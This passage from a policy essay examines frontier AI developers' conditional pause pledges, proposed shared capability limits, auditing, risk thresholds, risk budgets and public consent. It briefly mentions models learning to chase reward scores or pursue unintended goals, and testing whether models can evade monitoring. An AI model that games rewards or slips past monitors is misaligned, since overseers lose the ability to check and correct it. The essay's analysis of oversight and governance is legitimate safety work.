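Rivals could also follow a developer that weakens its commitments. Anthropic dropped its pause promise in February 2026, and GovAI worried that others would use this as an excuse to weaken their own promises. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August, but in response to its own models' growing capabilities, so this is not good evidence that it was following Anthropic.

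Anthropic also held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, reports that Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead by doing this. If he is right, rivals kept going and narrowed the gap. But they might have caught up even without the delay, and Amodei has an interest in presenting it as a sacrifice. Anthropic's example may have somewhat encouraged OpenAI to delay Astra in September, but OpenAI's own framework already required strong safeguards for such a model.

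OpenAI paused its own work twice that year. In August it began a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. On 9 September Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, promised that OpenAI would slow or stop work on systems it could not make safe enough, "as we have done before". In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) also called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. On 20 September, after the internet access incident, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

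Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's second pause began. Companies plan releases well ahead, so Anthropic would probably have released the model that week even without the pause. By late October, Anthropic had decided to delay training its next model by more than a month, citing security and alignment. It is unclear from the timing alone whether OpenAI's example influenced that decision, or whether the September pause influenced the White House accord that six companies signed on 29 September.

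OpenAI's pauses count against the idea that any pause by a leader is ruinous. OpenAI says the September pause hurt its competitive position, yet it released another frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. But these were short pauses to fix particular problems, and everyone could expect OpenAI to resume. They are poor evidence of what would happen if a company stopped indefinitely and said the technology was too dangerous to build.

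On 30 November, Anthropic said it had delayed the start of training from November to January and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. Rivals can hardly respond to restraint if they can't tell whether it's real. The blog notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay in a securities filing in October. The filing is better evidence of a real delay than the announcement, because a false statement in it could bring legal penalties.

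### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's conditional commitments apply in three situations, and in each of them somebody would have to verify what its rivals are doing:

| What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it then promises | What somebody would have to verify |
|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and no competitor soon will | To delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead | How capable rivals' unreleased models are |
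| All competitors that have such a model, or soon will, can make that strong argument | To match or exceed their overall level of safety, delaying if necessary | Whether rivals' arguments are sound and describe what they actually do |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could introduce at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay | How well the safeguard works and what it costs |

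The promise to match a better safeguard is the easiest to check, because a competitor could publish how the safeguard works and let outsiders test it. It is also the least demanding, since Anthropic doesn't have to delay anything.

Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead would give the public some protection, but it gives rivals no reason to slow down. A rival can end the delay by catching up. To apply the promise, Anthropic has to know about models that other companies are still training, and those companies have good commercial reasons to hide them. Anthropic said in November that it had met its threshold for automated research, which its policy uses to define "highly capable" models. But with OpenAI apparently so close, Anthropic would struggle to find clear evidence that no competitor would soon meet it too.

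One careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from its promise to match careful ones. If five competitors each had an independent 80% chance of showing that they had contained the risk, the chance that all five did would be only about 33%. Bostrom and colleagues treat this kind of case as the unilateralist's curse in reverse. Their example is the Norse god Baldr, who could leave the underworld only if everything in the world wept for him, and who had to stay because one giantess refused.

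In June 2026, Anthropic pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. The blog Tech Trenches concluded that Anthropic would never have to keep this pledge, because at least one rival would always refuse. A pledge could avoid this problem by taking effect once most leading developers had joined, or by requiring modest restraint at first and more as others joined.

Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals would also be a problem if every company copied it, because each could wait for evidence that all the others had contained the risk, and none would have to act first. GovAI points out that Anthropic's older policy started from a high level of safety, which the company could lower if rivals were careless. The new one starts lower and rises if rivals are careful or Anthropic is clearly ahead. When nobody knows what rivals are doing, only the older policy keeps the stricter safeguards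 in place.

Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of the three situations applies. Karnofsky defends making the promises depend on positive evidence. If Anthropic had to pause whenever it couldn't prove that its rivals were careless, he thinks it might have to sacrifice a lot for a pause that nobody considered useful. He regards the promises mainly as a sign of Anthropic's intentions, and says solving the coordination problem would take a stronger mechanism. But he thinks such promises could help prevent a race to the bottom if all the relevant companies took a similar approach and shared evidence of their safety.

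### Limits that every developer would share

OpenAI's leaders have supported coordinated limits since at least 2023, when their *Governance of superintelligence* suggested that the leading developers might agree to cap how fast AI capabilities grew each year. It also proposed an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to inspect the most powerful systems.

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different kind of limit, in which developers would agree not to go beyond a set level of capability until people reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He suggested basing the limit partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with lower figures being better. A perplexity of ten means, roughly, that the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose between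 ten equally likely continuations. According to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist...*, he didn't say what the first limit should be or when it should start.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, developed the idea on 30 November. They wanted limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, and these limits could rise as safeguards and human capabilities improved. Before passing each limit, developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards, starting with the ability to monitor their models reliably. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they cited the competitive disadvantage of the September pause as a reason for common standards, which would let a developer be cautious without falling behind.

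A common limit is a sensible proposal if the companies are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, because it would give each company some assurance that the others were holding back too, provided they could check. It would do much less to restrain a rival that prefers to race even when everyone else would stop.

Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's figures for pretraining loss, which is closely related to perplexity. One developer's disclosure led another to make a similar one within two weeks. That is a good sign for cooperation, although publishing a graph is much easier than delaying a model.

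Kaplan's main objection is that developers can make a model much more capable through reinforcement learning without changing its pretraining loss. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives figures from his article in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). They compare the loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on an index that combines many capability tests:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
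|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan adds that developers could game the measure, and that a limit on pretraining alone might push them to rely more on reinforcement learning. If the rewards are badly designed, a model can learn to chase high scores or pursue goals its developer didn't intend.

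These objections show that perplexity is a poor limit by itself, but Pachocki had also suggested using other measurements. Kaplan recommends testing finished models' capabilities, testing directly whether they can evade monitoring, and estimating how much AI is speeding up research. He also wants outside auditors working inside the companies and a waiting period before a company uses a new frontier model to develop the next one.

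Each of these would need a different kind of check. For a perplexity limit, auditors would have to test every company's model on the same secret set of texts before reinforcement learning began. They would also need to know about every large training run, or a company could submit one model and secretly train another. For a limit based on monitoring, they would need to try to get dangerous behaviour past each company's monitors. For a waiting period, they would need records of what staff and AI agents used the new model for. Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts safety research, so auditors would also have to decide whether a project counted as safety research, which Anthropic now decides for itself.

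Auditors with the employee-level access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September could do much of this. For example, they could confirm, without publishing a company's schedule, that it had delayed a training run.

Auditors could also reduce a danger that the race model points to, which is that a company could cut corners if it learned that it was only slightly ahead of or behind a rival. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that publishing OpenAI's perplexity figures would give competitors a clearer picture of its position. Auditors who saw every company's figures could report only whether each had stayed within the limit, without publishing the figures.

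Verification would still not make an unwilling company join. Amodei wants the US Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor, which would bind unwilling American companies. The law would not cover developers in China, so a careful American company would still need either an agreement between the two governments or a large enough lead to wait without being overtaken.

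## How much total risk is tolerable, and who may accept it

If frontier developers agreed on a common limit, someone would still have to decide how much risk it should allow. Regulators in other industries have made such decisions for decades, and often state the probability of disaster above which an activity must stop.

### How other industries limit disasters

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compared limits from several industries:

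| Activity | Harm | Unacceptable above | Acceptable below |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight hour | – |
| British nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
| British transport of dangerous substances | An accident that kills 1,000 people | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
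| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | An accident that kills 1,000 people | 1 in a billion a year | 1 in 100 billion a year |

The British and Swiss limits for 1,000 deaths differ by a factor of 100,000. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and that few had systematically weighed costs against benefits. An AI regulator therefore can't just look up the right limit.

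Between the two limits, an operator usually has to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). This means adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. Critics say this rule is vague and holds back innovation. It could be very demanding for AI. Suppose a safeguard cuts a model's chance of killing everyone by one in a million. That prevents 8,000 expected deaths, so if society values preventing a death at $2 million, the developer should be willing to spend at least $16 billion on the safeguard.

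For accidents that could kill many people at once, regulators often draw a curve showing how frequent accidents with at least N deaths may be. The curve slopes downwards, so deadlier accidents have to be rarer. In 2001 HSE suggested that an accident killing 50 or more people was intolerable if its probability exceeded one in 5,000 a year. If the permitted frequency F falls in proportion to the number of deaths, then

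F × N = 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01,

and an accident that kills 500 people may happen at most once in 50,000 years. The Dutch guideline for hazardous installations is steeper, with F equal to 0.001/N², so an accident with ten times as many deaths has to be a hundred times rarer. A regulator who uses the steeper curve considers one accident that kills 1,000 people worse than 100 accidents that kill ten each.

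Extending the British line to eight billion deaths gives a limit of about one in 800 billion a year. Nobody designed these curves for human extinction, and probably nobody could ever show that an AI system met such a limit. But a 1% chance of extinction over ten years, which some people might consider cautious, is about 0.1% a year, or about 800 million times the limit.

### Risk thresholds for AI

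Koessler and colleagues propose that AI companies also set risk thresholds, which define how much risk is too much. A company might say, for example, that its model must not raise the yearly chance of a major cyberattack by more than a certain number of percentage points. Most companies instead use capability thresholds, which require extra safeguards once a model can do something dangerous, such as give useful instructions for making a biological weapon.

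Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, because capabilities are much easier to test than risks. A company would first choose a tolerable level of risk, then work out how a capability could lead to harm, and then find the level of capability at which the risk would become intolerable without further safeguards. It would mostly rely on the capability threshold in its everyday decisions.

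Choosing the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. One remedy is to have a different assessor estimate each step of an attack, such as acquiring or releasing a pathogen, without estimating the overall risk.

Governments and companies have adopted only parts of this approach. Before Koessler and colleagues made their proposal, 16 companies had promised, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. Raman and colleagues note that 27 countries and the EU also announced that they would define thresholds before the next summit, in France, but that summit ended in February 2025 without any. Companies have mostly continued to define their thresholds by capabilities. California's 2025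 law on frontier AI defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars of damage, but it sets no maximum probability for such an incident.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has the most detailed rules on acceptable risk. A company that signs it must define measurable risk tiers, based at least on capabilities, and explain how it will use them to decide whether each risk and the model's overall risk are acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for uncertainty and may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. The code lets each company propose its own limit. It also applies to one company's models at a time, so every signatory could keep to its limit while the total risk kept growing.

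### Dividing a risk budget

Suppose society decided to accept a 1% chance of a catastrophe from AI over ten years, and that ten developers each made four releases a year. There would be 400 releases in that time, so if their risks were independent, each could carry a risk of about

1% / 400 = 0.0025%,

or one in 40,000. Each developer could use 0.1 percentage points over the decade. If the catastrophe killed everyone, the whole budget would amount to 80 million expected deaths. Society would also have to decide whether to renew it, because accepting 1% every decade adds up to 9.6% over a century.

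US regulators used to set separate limits for rocket launches, of 30 in a million for each of the three main dangers to people on the ground: debris, toxic gas and blast. In 2016 they replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which gave operators more freedom to choose which danger to reduce. AI developers would have to share a limit with their competitors, which is much harder.

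Equal shares would be the simplest division, but developers would dispute whether to divide the budget by company or by release. Dividing it by release would let a company claim more by releasing more models. Dividing it by company would make each one choose which of its releases were worth the risk, though a company might gain by splitting in two. Equal shares would also take no account of whether a model designs vaccines or writes slightly better advertisements.

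A regulator could instead give larger shares of the risk to releases that would do more good. This would get the most benefit from a fixed amount of risk, if the regulator could measure the benefits. Maritime regulators tried something similar. They worked out how much benefit would justify the risk of one death in aviation and applied the same ratio to ships, using company revenue to estimate the benefits. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue can miss much of what AI might contribute, such as basic scientific discoveries. Using revenue would also favour a profitable companion app over a free tool for doctors.

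Another option is to auction permits, as governments do for carbon emissions. If one developer could halve its model's risk for $20 million and another would need $200 million, trading would encourage the first to make the reduction and sell its spare permits. The public could receive the proceeds. But the highest bidder would be the company that expected the most profit, which might not be the one whose model did the most good. A rich company could also buy most of the permits and keep its rivals out. And inspectors can measure a power station's carbon dioxide emissions much more reliably than the chance that a model will cause a disaster, so a company could save money by underestimating its risk.

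A limit on the rate of increase most closely resembles some of the shared limits that OpenAI's leaders have proposed. Suppose the risk from all developers was 0.05% in the first year and could rise by at most 0.01 percentage points a year. If it rose by the maximum every year, the total would be about 0.95% in the first decade, just within the budget, but about 1.95% in the second. Such a limit gives people time to learn from each step, and it might be based on capability tests when nobody can measure the risk. It still needs a ceiling, or the total will eventually become intolerable.

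All these methods need somebody to track the total risk. Ten developers could each keep to 0.1 percentage points while five newcomers assumed they could each add the same, which would bring the total to 1.5% even though no company had exceeded what it thought was its share. The tracker would also have to know about models that companies use only internally, estimate everyone's risk by the same method, and account for models that become more dangerous together. Risk from a model with public weights would continue to count in later years. When the budget ran out, somebody would need the power to refuse the next release, even if it was safer than all the earlier ones.

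The budget's effect also depends on whose estimates the tracker uses. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which analyzes how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would tolerate for faster economic growth, reports risk estimates of about 10–25% from leaders of AI companies. The AI researcher Yann LeCun puts the risk below 0.01%. A 1% budget would hardly restrict anyone if LeCun is right, but the industry's plans already exceed it at least tenfold if the company leaders are right.

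Developers can't yet measure a risk as small as one in 40,000, so a precise risk budget would be mostly guesswork. A rough budget could still be useful. For example, it would show that a developer who can't rule out a 1% risk from one model is asking to use the whole world's allowance for a decade.

### What the benefits could justify

A 1% risk might be worth taking if AI did enough good. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that much higher risks could be worth accepting. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a patient with a fatal heart condition. Not building it isn't safe either, because about 170,000 people die every day, and everyone alive will die eventually unless medicine improves enormously.

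In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeded, it would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. If it failed, everyone would die at once. With x as the probability of failure, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

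Bostrom doesn't conclude that society should accept a 97% risk. He notes that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die immediately, and his later models allow for this reluctance. Its effect on the acceptable risk depends on how quickly extra years lose value. Suppose L more years of life are worth L^(1 − γ), where a higher γ means that later years count for less. The limit in the simple model then falls only to about 93% with Bostrom's γ of 0.26, but to 30% with a γ of 0.9.

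If AI is getting safer, waiting to deploy it lowers the risk of catastrophe, but people die in the meantime. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it, because researchers could learn the most about its safety by studying the real system.

Worldwide, 170,000 people die each day, so delaying superintelligence by a year would lead to at most 62 million extra deaths, or 0.8% of the world's population, even if it would have ended death on its first day. Counting only lives, a year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. Bostrom's models support less waiting than this. In them, one person in 40 dies each year. That rate matches an average of 40 years left to live, but it is about three times the actual death rate because most people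 alive today will not die soon. The models therefore overstate how many people would die during a short pause.

*Full speed ahead*, Häggström's reply to Bostrom, calls the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Some readers worried that people would quote the surgery comparison as support for acceleration and forget the assumptions behind it. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one defender of the paper wrote that considering only existing people may not be the correct moral view, but could be one part of it.

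The most important of these assumptions is that future people don't count. If humanity could otherwise expect another 80 billion lives, extinction would mean losing 88 billion lives instead of eight billion, and a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by 0.07 percentage points. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be best for people who care about all future generations. But extinction from another cause, such as an engineered pandemic, would also prevent those future lives, so people who care about them should still want AI that can reduce other dangers. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* compares the risk from AI with these background risks and finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity.

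It also finds that selfish developers who value their own survival should take riskier gambles than humanity should, so spreading safety techniques might not always reduce the danger. For example, a developer might refuse to launch a system with a 20% chance of disaster but launch it once a new technique cut the chance to 10%. If society would accept only 1%, the technique would have made the world more dangerous.

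The risk worth accepting also varies widely between people. If success added 20 years to everyone's life, someone with 60 years left should accept a risk of up to 25% to maximise their life expectancy, while someone with eight years left should accept up to 71%. Bostrom infers that old, sick and poor people generally have more reason to want superintelligence soon, and that giving priority to the worst off therefore favours an earlier launch. This is a good objection to the assumption that caution always protects the vulnerable. But it relies on poor people getting the new medicines, and a developer that sells its model to rich companies has done little to ensure that.

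Averages can hide an even more serious unfairness. Killing 97% of people so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years would also raise average life expectancy, from 40 years to 42, but almost nobody would defend it. In Bostrom's model everyone shares the same fate, so nobody gains from other people's deaths. But somebody else would decide for everyone whether to accept the risk from AI, unlike surgery, which the patient chooses.

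Expected-value arguments can also give enormous weight to tiny probabilities. A developer might argue that its model has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction, and a critic might reply that it has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction. Nobody can estimate either figure, yet the calculation would depend on the difference between them. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested treating any probability below one in 10,000 as zero, because a healthy man of 56 ignores roughly that chance of dying within a day. Under his rule, the one-in-40,000 risk from each release in the budget would be treated as zero, but the 1% total would still count. If people ignore small probabilities at all, they should first add up the risks that belong together.

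### The benefits of one more release

Bostrom's patient gets the whole benefit from a single operation. A frontier developer is usually deciding whether to release a somewhat better model that will not end ageing. The developer can't count all the benefits of AI in favour of that release while counting only the risk that the release adds.

The risk budget, a 0.0025% chance of killing everyone, amounts to 200,000 expected deaths, slightly more than the number of people who die in a day. If a release brought forward a cure for every cause of death by about 28 hours, the lives saved would offset that risk. A model that greatly speeds up medical research might plausibly do this, but an update that makes a chatbot more entertaining almost certainly wouldn't. At a risk of 1%, the release would have to bring the cure forward by about 15 months.

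If a competitor would release an equally good research model three months later, a developer's release brings its medical benefits forward by only three months. A developer that says rivals would create the danger anyway should usually admit that they would also create many of the benefits. It can still claim benefits specific to its own model, such as better safeguards or free access for hospitals in poor countries.

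Faster growth justifies less risk than longer lives do, at least for people who are already comfortable. Bostrom cites work by the economist Charles Jones, who found that the best choice depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth becomes less valuable as people get richer. Jones also found that society could tolerate a much higher total risk if AI reduced mortality as well. Someone with a good income would be foolish to risk their life to double it, but might reasonably take the same risk to cure a fatal disease. A developer should therefore say what kind of benefit it expects its model to bring.

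### What the public thinks

Calculations like Bostrom's may help people decide how much risk to accept, but they don't determine who should decide. At the G7 summit in June 2026, Sam Altman said that democratic institutions and society as a whole must shape the technology's future, "not just... the companies", according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). Recent surveys give some idea of what Americans want:

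| Survey | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | 86% want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | 27% think it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI, and 6% name AI as one of their top two issues |
| Research!America, 2020–2026 | US polls with Zogby Analytics | The share who chose a statement about AI's "significant risks" rose from about 33% to 49% |

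In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters also chose between pairs of policies, and preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative, including no regulation. This is good evidence that they don't want companies to regulate themselves, but weaker evidence of what they would give up for safety, because an off switch sounds more attractive before people hear its drawbacks.

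*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a puzzling combination of fear and indifference. "Don't care" is probably too strong, because respondents could name only two issues, and someone who fears extinction may still worry more about next month's rent. They may also think that no candidate would do anything about AI, so it would be a mistake to treat their not naming AI as consent to the risk.

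Research!America's *As AI becomes mainstream, public opinion shifts* asked people to choose between AI's "tremendous potential" to improve life and risks "such as job loss, loss of privacy, or data abuse". The change in their answers is therefore weak evidence about their attitude to a catastrophe.

None of these results shows what chance of catastrophe people would accept, or for what benefits. People might also need help answering that question, since a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey of 2,000 American adults found that most claimed at least a basic understanding of AI but few considered themselves experts. A randomly chosen panel of citizens who heard evidence from both sides for several days could give a more considered answer than a poll, but it would only advise the people with the power to decide.

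### Whether anyone has given permission

Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to set risk thresholds. For a public decision to authorise the total risk, the public would need to know roughly how large that risk is. A body accountable to the public would then have to decide how much risk to accept and have the power to stop companies from exceeding that limit.

The EU comes closest to democratic consent to this risk. Elected representatives passed its AI Act, which lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. But neither the Act nor the code of practice specifies how much total risk Europeans have agreed to bear, and under the code each company proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk. Europeans have authorised a system for supervising developers, which is a democratic achievement, without approving any particular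 level of risk, such as a 1% chance of catastrophe.

The US government can also stop a deployment. In June 2026 it barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models offline to comply, but disputed that the government's security concern justified this. The order shows that a government can intervene without a licensing system, but it only restricted who could use two models and set no general limit on risk.

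The government also has a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which supports an executive order of 2 June. It decided to keep the rules private, which made smaller AI companies unhappy, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocates urged President Trump in a letter that September to publish the framework. People can't be said to have accepted a standard they aren't allowed to read, though there may be good reasons to keep the details of dangerous tests secret.

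Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Each company promised four layers of oversight: controls on its models during training and deployment, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to make sure the company fixes any problems. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

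The accord could make AI safer, particularly if the auditors are good. But it doesn't provide for a common auditor appointed by the government or specify a single way to test models, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The auditors would check whether a company's controls work as intended. They could truthfully report that every control worked while the model still carried a risk that nobody outside the company had agreed to. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the signatories acknowledging that it might make sense to turn these steps into law. Until then, a company can leave without breaking any law, and others never joined. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign.

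Canada, France, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, announced on 9 November, along with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, warn others early about emerging threats and shut down systems that go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Tests should cover loss of control as well as misuse, and a public directory would include results that are not sensitive, which would help people learn what risks they face. But the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), and the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

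Neither agreement amounts to public authorisation of the total risk. Governments signed both, but no legislature voted to accept a level of danger, and neither agreement gives anyone the power to refuse a release because the industry has already imposed too much risk. A company that keeps its promises under them can fairly say that it submits to more scrutiny than before, but not that the public has agreed to the remaining risk.

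Even a vote in a national parliament would cover only some of the people at risk. Britain's nuclear regulator can consult people who live near a power station, but an AI catastrophe could reach anyone. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, and the six countries that signed the Paris Call have less than 2% between them. An international agreement could include many more people, but some of them live under undemocratic governments that could not claim to speak for them. Children and future generations would have no vote. Since older people have more to gain from an early launch, a majority in an ageing country could approve a gamble that was much worse for the young.
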